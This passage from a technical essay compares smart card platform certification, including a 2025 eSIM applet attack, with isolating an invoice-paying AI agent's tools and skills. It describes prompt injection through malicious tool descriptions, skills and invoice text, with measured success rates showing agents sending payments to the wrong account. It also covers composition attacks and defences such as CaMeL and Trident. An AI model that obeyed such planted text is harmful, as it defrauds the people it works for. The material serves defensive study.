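In these rules, a *platform* is the chip and its operating system. An *open platform* can take new applications after the card reaches its user, and a *closed platform* cannot. An *isolating platform* keeps applications separate from one another and from the platform, and protects each application's data. Certification bodies certify an open platform as a closed one if it doesn't guarantee isolation.

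*Known applications* are those the laboratory took into account during the evaluation, even if they are outside the target of evaluation. All others are *unknown applications*. An unknown application may be ordinary software that a reputable company wrote after the evaluation.

Loading an unknown application changes the environment of the target of evaluation but not the target itself. (A change to the platform needs the usual maintenance or re-evaluation.) A new environment can still invalidate a certificate, as it did for the firewall on the shop counter. The procedure therefore sets four conditions that give reason to believe the certified security remains intact after an application is loaded.

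### The four conditions

The first two conditions are security objectives for the platform (labelled O). The other two are objectives for its environment (labelled OE), which the people who verify and load applications must meet.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens for an unknown application |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | The platform isolates all applications from one another, even if one is hostile | The laboratory has already tested the isolation |
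| O2 | Before activating an application loaded after delivery, the platform checks that it is the file somebody verified and that the proof of verification is genuine | The laboratory has already tested this check |
| OE1 | Somebody verifies every application against the platform's rules before it is activated | Restriction on use |
| OE2 | Evidence shows that the application has not changed since its verification, and that the verification is authentic | Restriction on use |

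For a known application, the laboratory confirms OE1 and normally OE2, though it may accept the developer's evidence that the verification took place. It can't confirm either condition for software that doesn't exist yet, so the certification report lists both as restrictions on use. The certificate's claims then hold only if whoever loads an unknown application follows the platform developer's guidance.

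One guide contains the rules an application must obey to preserve the isolation. Another explains how to protect the loading process, including its cryptographic keys. The laboratory evaluates both guides, although it will never see the applications. The isolation rules apply to every application on the card, even those that nobody intends to certify, such as a loyalty scheme, because any application that broke the isolation could endanger all the others.

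If an application is loaded before the manufacturer delivers the card, audited procedures at the manufacturer's site can be enough evidence for OE2. If it is loaded after delivery, only technical measures count, because auditors cannot supervise cards that people are carrying.

### Why isolation depends on verification

Java Card, Oracle's technology for running small programs called *applets* on cards, shows how the conditions work together. A developer compiles an applet into *bytecode*, simple instructions that a program on the card, the *virtual machine*, carries out one by one. While applets run, the card's *firewall* confines each to its own area of memory. An applet can use another's data only if the other explicitly offers to share it.

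The firewall works only if applets handle memory in the permitted way. If a malicious applet could make the card treat an ordinary number as the address of an object in memory, it might read a payment applet's keys despite the firewall. To prevent this, a *bytecode verifier* examines the applet before it runs. Among other things, it checks that the applet uses only legal instructions, never jumps outside its own code and never turns a number into a reference to an object. Sun Microsystems, which owned Java Card before Oracle, called the firewall and bytecode verification the two cornerstones of the platform's security in its *Java Card Protection Profile Collection* (2006).

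The verifier applies the same fixed rules to every applet, whether it serves as a bus ticket or a bank card, and a fraudulent applet can pass. But an applet that has passed can attack other applets on the card only through operations that the firewall controls. A laboratory can therefore test protection against hostile applications without knowing which ones will be installed.

Most cards have too little memory and processing power to run all these checks. Oracle's profile therefore assumes that another computer verifies the applet before it reaches the card. Somebody could alter the applet on the way, so the card also needs the protection of O2 and OE2.

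### One ticket applet, from verification to activation

In a hypothetical example, a mobile operator issues a SIM card with a certified open and isolating platform. The certification report lists a payment applet as a known application. Two years later, a bus company writes a ticket applet, and the operator wants to add it to cards already in customers' phones.

1. The bus company writes the applet according to the platform's isolation rules and converts it into the file format that the card accepts.
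2. A *verification authority*, which could be the operator or a separate firm, runs the latest bytecode verifier on the file. It also checks any extra isolation rules for this platform, and that the software libraries the applet needs match those on the card. This meets OE1.
3. The authority signs the file to prove that it verified this exact version, which meets OE2.
4. The operator and the card authenticate each other, and the operator sends the file in small pieces.
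5. The card checks the signature, as O2 requires. If somebody has changed a single byte since step 3, the check fails and the card refuses to install the applet.
6. The card links the applet to its libraries, registers it under a unique identifier and activates it. From then on, the firewall enforces O1.

The applications on the card no longer match those in the certification report. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules, the card can still be considered certified as long as every application on it complies with the platform's constraints. The bank whose payment applet is on the card can therefore keep relying on the finding that other applets cannot read that applet's keys.

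The certificate does not cover the quality of the ticket applet, which might charge the wrong fare or protect its own secrets badly. *TCA Java Card Stepping Stones* (Veneroso, 2025), a presentation on secure applets, advises developers to erase sensitive data at the end of each session and to avoid outdated random number generators. An applet could ignore both recommendations and still pass bytecode verification. It would put the bus company's passengers at risk, but it could not reach the payment applet's keys.

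The bank still has to decide whether to believe that steps 2 and 3 took place. It can take the operator's word or have the scheme check. The platform must list its applications on request, so the bank can at least find out that the ticket applet is installed.

### Adding the applet to the certificate

If the bank wants more than the operator's word, the platform's developer can apply for ordinary maintenance. The developer has to describe the ticket applet's main functions and supply the same kind of evidence about OE1 and OE2 that the laboratory received for the known applications. If the applet went through the verification and loading process that the laboratory had already evaluated, and the audits of any sites involved are still valid, the certification body can issue a maintenance report that covers the applet.

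This costs much less than a new evaluation because the certification body only needs to know that the applet went through the approved process. Nobody has tested whether the applet sells tickets securely.

If the bus company wants the applet certified too, it can request a *composite evaluation*. The laboratory reuses the platform's results and evaluates the applet and platform together as a new target of evaluation. It tests the applet's own security functions and confirms that the applet follows the isolation rules. The laboratory also has to consider all other applications known by then, including any that became known after the platform's certification.

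In a composite evaluation, the laboratory compares what the applications on a card do, because isolation doesn't prevent every harmful combination. The Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of an electronic passport, which cannot share a card with an application that transmits the holder's identity without their consent. Both might pass verification and stay within their own memory, but together they would defeat the purpose of the passport's privacy rules. If only some combinations are safe, the developer has to submit each of those.

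Because of this check, the certification body can add an unknown application through maintenance only if the certified one places no such constraints on other applications on the card. For a passport that does constrain them, someone has to examine what the new application does, and verifying its bytecode is not enough.

### An eSIM that ran an unverified applet

Smart cards have also shown what happens when people fail to meet the conditions. An *eSIM* is a chip that stores mobile subscriptions as downloadable files called *profiles*. One chip can hold profiles from several operators, and each profile can contain applets. Members of the Trusted Connectivity Alliance, the industry association where Veneroso chairs a working group, shipped about half a billion eSIMs in 2024.

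Security Explorations, a Polish research laboratory, reported weaknesses in Java Card's virtual machine to Oracle in 2019. Most involved missing checks on whether an instruction was handling the right type of data. According to the laboratory's *eSIM security*, Oracle treated them as "security concerns" that did not affect its production software. This fit the Java Card model, in which the verifier should reject an applet that exploits such weaknesses before it reaches a card.

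In 2025 the laboratory loaded an unverified applet onto a certified eSIM card from the vendor Kigen and gained access to the card's memory. It extracted the private key that identified the card to operators' servers. With that key, it downloaded unencrypted copies of profiles it had bought from several operators, including AT&T, Vodafone and Orange. In a test on Orange's Polish network, it copied one of its own profiles to a second phone. Once switched on, the second phone received the calls and text messages meant for the first.

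The card had many protections, including a tamper-resistant chip, an applet firewall and separation between profiles, but the researchers got past all of them with software. Strong hardware did not stop an attack through a part that the evaluation took for granted. The same was true of the IBM card, whose physical defences nobody had to break.

### Which condition failed

GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025), guidance from the mobile industry's main association, explains how the applet got onto the card. The card contained a *test profile*, a standard profile for testing phones. An older version of GSMA's public specification for such profiles included the keys for installing applets, so anyone who read it could install one. The applet had not gone through bytecode verification.

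OE1 failed because nobody had verified the applet. OE2 also failed, because published keys cannot prove that a file comes from someone who verified it. The card's own check may well have worked as designed, but it evidently accepted the loading keys alone, which are weaker evidence than the proof of verification O2 requires.

The parties disagree about whether O1 also failed. Oracle argued that the attack revealed no vulnerability in its specifications or verifier, because the specifications require verification before an applet runs (Security Explorations, *Oracle response to eUICC compromise notification*, 2025). In its bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025), the vendor, Kigen, concentrates on the test profile and stresses that an attacker needs both physical access to the chip and the known keys. Security Explorations argues that the real fault is in the virtual machine and that the test profile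 is only one way to reach it. In its view, an attacker who knew the keys to any other profile could exploit the same fault, possibly over the air.

Oracle's position is consistent with the wording of the 2013 rules, under which isolation is guaranteed only if every application has passed verification. But a platform can be built to limit the damage from an application that has not. Security Explorations tried the method it had used on Kigen's card on one from Giesecke+Devrient. That card also let applets confuse types of data, but it arranged its memory differently, and the method did not work directly. Kigen had tried to add its own defence, with checks on almost all of the virtual machine's roughly 180 instructions, but Security Explorations found more than 100 places where the checks were inadequate. A second layer of defence is therefore possible but hard to build well, and it does not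 replace verification.

### Who was supposed to run the verifier?

Oracle's specifications require bytecode verification but leave each industry to work out how to enforce it, which the mobile industry had not done. Security Explorations' *GSMA inquiry around eUICC / eSA certification scheme* (2025) reproduces answers in which GSMA staff confirmed that none of the association's specifications for downloading profiles required bytecode verification. They also wrote that these vulnerabilities had been outside the initial scope of GSMA's certification programme. The card's security therefore depended on the assumption that bytecode had been verified, although no rule obliged operators to ensure this.

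Harald Welte, a telecoms engineer who blogs as laforge, traces the problem to a change in who holds the keys (*Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard*, 2025). On a bank card, only the issuing bank can load applets. The bank bears the loss if the card is insecure, so it has good reason to run the verifier. The same was true of a traditional SIM card with a single operator. An eSIM contains profiles from several operators, each with its own keys, and one operator's carelessness can expose the others' secrets. Governments or intelligence agencies may also put pressure on some operators.

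The number of operators makes the assumption much less safe. There are more than 500 worldwide. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of installing an unverified applet in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

The applet would reach only phones with that operator's profile. But the Kigen case shows that one compromised chip can yield a key that other operators' servers trust.

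The move to eSIMs also made OE1 harder for honest developers to meet. Veneroso explains that each certified SIM card used to come with its own security guidelines, which varied with the operating system. A developer could check an applet against the guidelines for its intended card. An applet in an eSIM profile may end up on almost any certified eSIM, so its developer cannot check it against every set of guidelines. The Trusted Connectivity Alliance has combined most of the recommendations into a common set, which is a practical solution, but a platform may still depend on a recommendation that the common set leaves out.

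### How the industry repaired the process

Kigen paid Security Explorations $30,000 and distributed a patch to millions of eSIMs. The patch strengthens the virtual machine and stops anyone from installing applets in test profiles. Kigen explained in its bulletin that it banned installation because there is currently no reliable way to enforce bytecode verification in those profiles. It therefore judged it better to block applets than to accept them on a card that could not guarantee OE1.

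Security Explorations could not test the patch because Kigen would supply it only to customers, though the company offered to patch the researchers' cards itself. In late July the researchers found the original weaknesses in a card sold under another brand. They also reported a separate flaw in how Kigen's cards updated their built-in software.

GSMA revised the test profile so that its loading keys are confidential and specific to each profile. In its guidance, GSMA restates OE1 and OE2, recommending that every applet pass verification and that nobody alter it afterwards. It makes the operator that owns a profile responsible for ensuring that every applet has passed, but leaves protection against later alteration to "the deployment process" without naming a company. The companies running the download servers are only supposed to tell operators that verification is required. The Hacker News'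 *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the new eSIM specifications, then in draft, will make bytecode verification mandatory. According to Veneroso, the specifications were still being updated in December 2025.

Developers also often send applets to profile makers in a file format that leaves out information the verifier needs. Veneroso therefore recommends that the developer run the verifier before converting the file, and send a report with a hash of each component. The profile maker then compares the hashes with the file it received. This detects any alteration between the two companies, but the card doesn't receive the report, so an operator that skipped the comparison could still load any applet.

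Welte wants cards to verify all bytecode themselves, or to stop running applets if they cannot. This would remove the need to trust any operator, but many existing chips have only tens of kilobytes of working memory, and many operators insist on applets in their profiles. Security Explorations suggests running the verifier on the download servers. In July 2025, 44 accredited sites could deliver profiles, a much smaller group to supervise than 500 operators. The card would still rely on the server to run the check and would have no evidence that the server had done so.

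Oracle's profile mentions a third arrangement, in which the card refuses any applet not signed by a designated verification authority, so an operator's own keys would no longer be enough to install an unverified applet. This is closer to the 2013 conditions than the other two, because the card would check proof of verification and would not have to repeat the verification. The industry would have to agree on who runs the authority, and every operator would have to wait for its signature before adding an applet.

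## Why an agent's tools are not isolated from one another, and what would change that

The company could try the smart card arrangement with its invoice agent, with the harness accepting the 11 March skill only if it met the same four conditions. The conditions on integrity and proof carry over well, the one on verification only in part, and the one on isolation hardly at all.

| Condition | What it requires | For the 11 March skill |
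|---|---|---|
| O2 | A check of the file and its proof of verification before activation | The harness can do this |
| OE2 | Evidence that nobody has changed the file since its verification | A signed hash provides it |
| OE1 | Verification against the platform's rules | Possible for code, but not for instructions in plain language |
| O1 | Isolation, even from hostile applications | Missing, because all tools share the model's input |

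To meet O2 and OE2, a reviewer would hash the skill's files and sign the hash, and the harness would check the hash and signature before loading the skill. Unlike most cards, a harness on an ordinary server has enough memory to repeat any automatic check itself.

A signature covers only the files in the package. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can have the agent download a second, malicious skill. The harness therefore has to apply the same check to everything the agent fetches. Even then, a hash cannot reveal changes inside a remote service.

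### No bytecode verifier for plain language

Software can check the code in a skill against fixed rules, as a bytecode verifier checks an applet, but it cannot check the skill's instructions this way, because whether an instruction is harmful depends on the circumstances. An instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an address is routine if the address belongs to the company's accountant, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. Skill scanners can therefore only estimate whether a skill is malicious.

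In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. By default, Cisco's scanner found 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With its optional language model switched on, it found 85% and flagged 40 harmless ones. They then built a system that also runs each skill in a sandbox, blocks dangerous actions and records the attempts. It found 85% of the malicious skills and flagged only five harmless ones. Watching what a skill does evidently helps, although one run without a dangerous action does not show that a skill is harmless.

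These rates may not hold for skills from other sources. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined public collections into a set of 9,740 skills and trained three detectors on the skills' text. On skills from collections not used in training, the strongest detector still found 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The ready-made scanners that raised few false alarms found only a small fraction of the malicious skills.

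Scanners also miss malicious instructions in content they do not read, such as images. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put such instructions into the images that accompany 36 skills, and none of five scanners flagged more than 11.1% of the skills. Most of the alerts concerned material that was already in the clean versions.

People disagree about the verdicts too. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, reviewers independently examined 359 flagged skills and disagreed about 121 of them. In *Context Matters* (2026), scanners flagged between 17% and 42% of the skills they examined, depending on the scanner, though they did not all examine the same skills.

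Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner performs as well as Truong-Le and colleagues' system did. It would flag 85 malicious skills and 825 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged skills would be malicious. It would pass about 9,090 skills, 15 of them malicious, reducing the malicious share from 1% of the registry to about 0.17% of the skills that passed.

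That makes a scanner a useful filter, but an attacker can run an open-source scanner themselves and reword a skill until it passes. An attacker gains much less by rewriting an applet until it passes the bytecode verifier, because the changes needed to pass remove the applet's means of getting around the firewall.

### One input for every tool

The company can run each tool in a separate process, so that the PDF tool's code cannot read the bank password that the payment tool uses. This is worth doing, but it does not isolate the tools in the smart card sense. The harness puts the descriptions of all the tools, and later their outputs, into the same model input. As Zhou notes, tool definitions and the user's words are indistinguishable sequences of tokens inside the model. A sentence in the PDF tool's description can therefore change how the agent uses the payment tool, even when the two tools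 run in separate processes.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often malicious descriptions have this effect in *MCPTox*. They prepared 1,348 test cases using 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers. In each case, the model's input listed one server's genuine tools and an added tool with a malicious description, and the user made an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to do the harm.

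Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable settings were often more vulnerable, and switching on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-32b from 23.7% to 58.5%. Agents almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time. The most successful type of attack, which worked 46.7% of the time, altered a detail of an action the user had requested. The invoice agent, for example, could make the payment the user asked for but send it to the wrong account number.

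The added tool never ran in any of the successful attacks, so confining its code would have prevented none of them.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested each model on 949 cases with malicious text in tool outputs instead of tool descriptions. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect which attacks their benchmark includes, since stronger attacks have worked on every leading model in large-scale tests. A laboratory could not certify a low success rate as isolation, because the rate may change with the next model or the next kind of attack.

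### Tools that are harmless alone

An agent can also do harm with tools that have nothing wrong with them individually. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a small example. Suppose a forbidden result *f* requires two abilities, *a* and *b*, at the same time:

{*a*, *b*} → *f*

A component with only *a* cannot reach *f*, and neither can one with only *b*, so both pass inspection. An agent with both components can reach *f*. For the invoice agent, *a* could be searching the ledger, *b* sending e-mails and *f* leaking the accounts. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) similarly proves that a reviewer who examines each skill separately cannot observe the unsafe sequences that two skills make possible together.

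The proofs do not show how common such combinations are. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for them among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. The 651 skills that passed an individual check form 211,575 pairs. In 22.25% of these pairs, the combined abilities matched one of ten dangerous patterns, such as reading files and sending data over the network. A human audit of 200 matches put the share of real risks at only 18.2%, which suggests that about 4% of all pairs, or more than 8,000, carry a risk that no check of single skills would find. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single auditor, who had already seen the verdicts of two language models.

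An agent with a dangerous pair of skills will not necessarily use them dangerously. In the same study, six models received an explicit request to download and run a suspicious program. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a pair that matched the pattern, so the request mattered more than the skills.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, found a much larger effect when the request looked ordinary. They tested 150 cases in which one skill could find a target and another could act on it. The average rate of harm was at most 1.4% with only one of the skills installed and 33.6% with both. With both installed, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The gap between one skill and two comes partly from the scoring, which counted a trial as harmful only if the agent acted on a target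 it had discovered with the other skill.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Agents were asked to install a malicious skill, with or without a prior endorsement from a review skill. The endorsement raised the average installation rate across five models from 1.1% to 83.9%. A review skill's output can therefore change what an agent does with the next skill, which isolation is supposed to prevent.

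### How many combinations there are to test

The invoice agent's eight tools form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs and 2⁸ = 256 subsets, counting the empty set. A ninth tool adds eight pairs, one with each existing tool, and another 256 subsets.

Isolation largely removes the need to evaluate each combination of applications separately. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's rules, a certificate for an open and isolating platform also covers cards with any subset of the known applications. One evaluation of a card with eight known applications can therefore cover all 256 subsets. If someone adds a ninth, checking that the new application obeys the platform's rules may be enough.

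Without isolation, adding the ninth tool creates 256 untested combinations of tools. It can also invalidate earlier test results, because the tool's description is in the model's input even during tasks that do not use the tool. An agent that handled domestic invoices correctly in every test on 1 March may handle them differently once the new description is in its input.

The company may not need to test all 256 subsets. If the harness always loads all nine tools, the company can repeat its 299-invoice test on that set alone. But if the harness loads tools and skills only when a task needs them, many of the subsets will occur. Testing all 256 subsets on 299 invoices each would take 76,544 runs, more than six years' worth of the company's invoices. A certification body that wanted to approve a catalogue of 1,000 tools, from which customers could choose freely, would have 499,500 pairs to test,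 in addition to any larger sets.

Most of these combinations are probably harmless, and a laboratory could concentrate on tools that send data or move money. But to leave out the other tools safely, it would need a reason to believe that they cannot affect the dangerous ones, and isolation would provide that reason.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, puts a boundary inside the agent by dividing the work between two models. It might handle an invoice as follows.

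1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that extracts the supplier and the amount, looks up the supplier and submits a payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step requires reading the invoice, it passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy, which might forbid paying an account number that came from an invoice.

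The design guarantees that text in an invoice cannot add a step to the program, so a planted request to e-mail the ledger to a stranger has no effect if the program contains no such step. The text can still influence which of the program's branches the interpreter takes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks, each shared by several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a separate security benchmark, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The experiments used no security policies, so they tested only the protection of the program's steps. A strict policy would probably block more attacks, but also some legitimate tasks.

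In all the attacks that still worked, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as trusted. The system as a whole therefore broke its guarantee even though each agent kept its own. Passing untrusted text through a separate channel stopped the remaining attacks and lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that split its invoice agent into one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them would also need this channel.

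### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted because the planning model needs them to write its program. It therefore isolates the agent from the people who send invoices but not from the people who write its tools. A malicious tool description like those in MCPTox would go straight to the planning model, as would the text of a new skill.

The company could narrow this gap by writing its own descriptions of outside tools. It could also give the skill of 11 March only to the quarantined model, which would use it to read the foreign format and return a supplier, an amount and an account number. The skill might still produce a wrong number, but it could not make the agent call a tool.

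Some tasks do not fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the planning model cannot write a program in advance if the steps are in the untrusted data, as when an employee tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in a supplier's e-mail.

An attacker can also exploit the program's choice of branch. Suppose the program pays an invoice immediately if it is marked overdue and otherwise waits for an employee. A fraudster can trigger immediate payment by writing "overdue" on the invoice. No forbidden value reaches the payment tool, so a check on the origin of its inputs finds nothing wrong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses machine-checked proofs, similarly finds that labels that track data but not the choice of steps are not enough for some plans.

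### Limiting how much the data can decide

*Trident* (2026) is a newer design for tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text, such as an e-mail. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the e-mail, but it receives only answers from a fixed list. It has no access to free text, though the agent can still pass that text to a tool if the policy allows. A third model selects and narrows the rules for the task before any model processes the e-mail, and ordinary monitoring software checks every model's output.

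The monitor also limits how much the planning model can learn. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit of a budget β, and a choice among eight options costs three. Signals that an attacker can trigger, such as a failed call, use up a second budget σ. For a given task, the attacker can then choose among at most this many courses of action:

2^(β + σ)

With β = 4 and σ = 1, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. One of them could still be paying a forged invoice, so the formula does not make them safe. A *root policy* limits the harm. An administrator writes it in advance, every tool call must comply with it, and neither the agent nor the user can override it.

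Computer-checked proofs show that the bound holds and that the root policy is enforced, without assuming that any of the models behaves correctly. This helps certification because the company could replace a model without losing either guarantee, although the new model might complete fewer tasks. On a benchmark of 45 tasks in which the agent had to read untrusted data, *Trident* completed between 54% and 74% under attack, depending on the model. This was more on average than any other defence in the comparison. When a person could approve or reject doubtful calls, none of the tested attacks succeeded.

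The proofs assume that tools work as specified and accurately report trusted details, such as an e-mail's sender. They therefore cover a malicious invoice, but not a payment tool that sends money to a different account from the one in the call.

### Permissions for each tool

A simpler measure is to give each tool only the permissions it needs. This limits what a tool's own code can do, but it would not have stopped the attacks in MCPTox, where the agent did the harm with a genuine tool that was permitted to act. Surapani and colleagues therefore want permission checks to cover both whose authority the agent is using and whether the text that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it. The second check again requires tracking where text came from.

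A company can also check permissions for the whole set of tools. The study of ClawHub pairs proposes a check at installation that combines a new skill's abilities with those the agent already has and blocks or warns about dangerous patterns. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it reports only patterns that the new skill completes. The invoice agent can already read documents and send e-mails, so a new skill that did both would raise no new warning about leaking data.

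### A certified core with restricted extensions

By combining these measures, the company could get fairly close to an open and isolating platform. The certified core would consist of the monitor, its fixed policy and the screen on which employees approve payments. Extensions would have to follow four rules:

- The planning model sees only descriptions that the company has written.
- A new tool or skill returns values of fixed types, such as an amount or a date, and any free text stays sealed.
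- The monitor allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register, which no extension can edit.
- All payments count towards a daily total, including payments from separate tasks.

A laboratory could then write hostile extensions to test the claim that no extension can cause payments to an unregistered account, or payments totalling more than €20,000 a day, without a named employee's approval. Only four of the twenty payments of €4,900 would fit within that daily limit, so the rest would need approval. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems, but *Trident*'s policies can already count calls and compare them with earlier ones.

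To extend this claim to a ninth tool, the company would then need to check only that the tool connects through the restricted interface. It would still need an acceptance test to show that the tool reads invoices well, just as a certified card's isolation does not show that a ticket applet charges the right fare.

These restrictions would exclude many useful skills that change how the agent works rather than just supply it with information. A skill for converting foreign invoices works with the restrictions because it only has to return values. A skill for negotiating later payment dates has to influence the agent's plan, so it would need a fresh evaluation.

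Some fraudulent or mistaken payments would also remain possible because they involve only permitted actions. A registered supplier could inflate an invoice, or a faulty PDF tool could confuse one registered supplier with another. The monitor could catch many of these cases by comparing each invoice with its purchase order. For electricity bills and other invoices without a purchase order, the payment limits would be the only protection. The agent would also pay a registered supplier that billed the exact amount of a genuine order but never delivered the goods, unless somebody had recorded the missing delivery.
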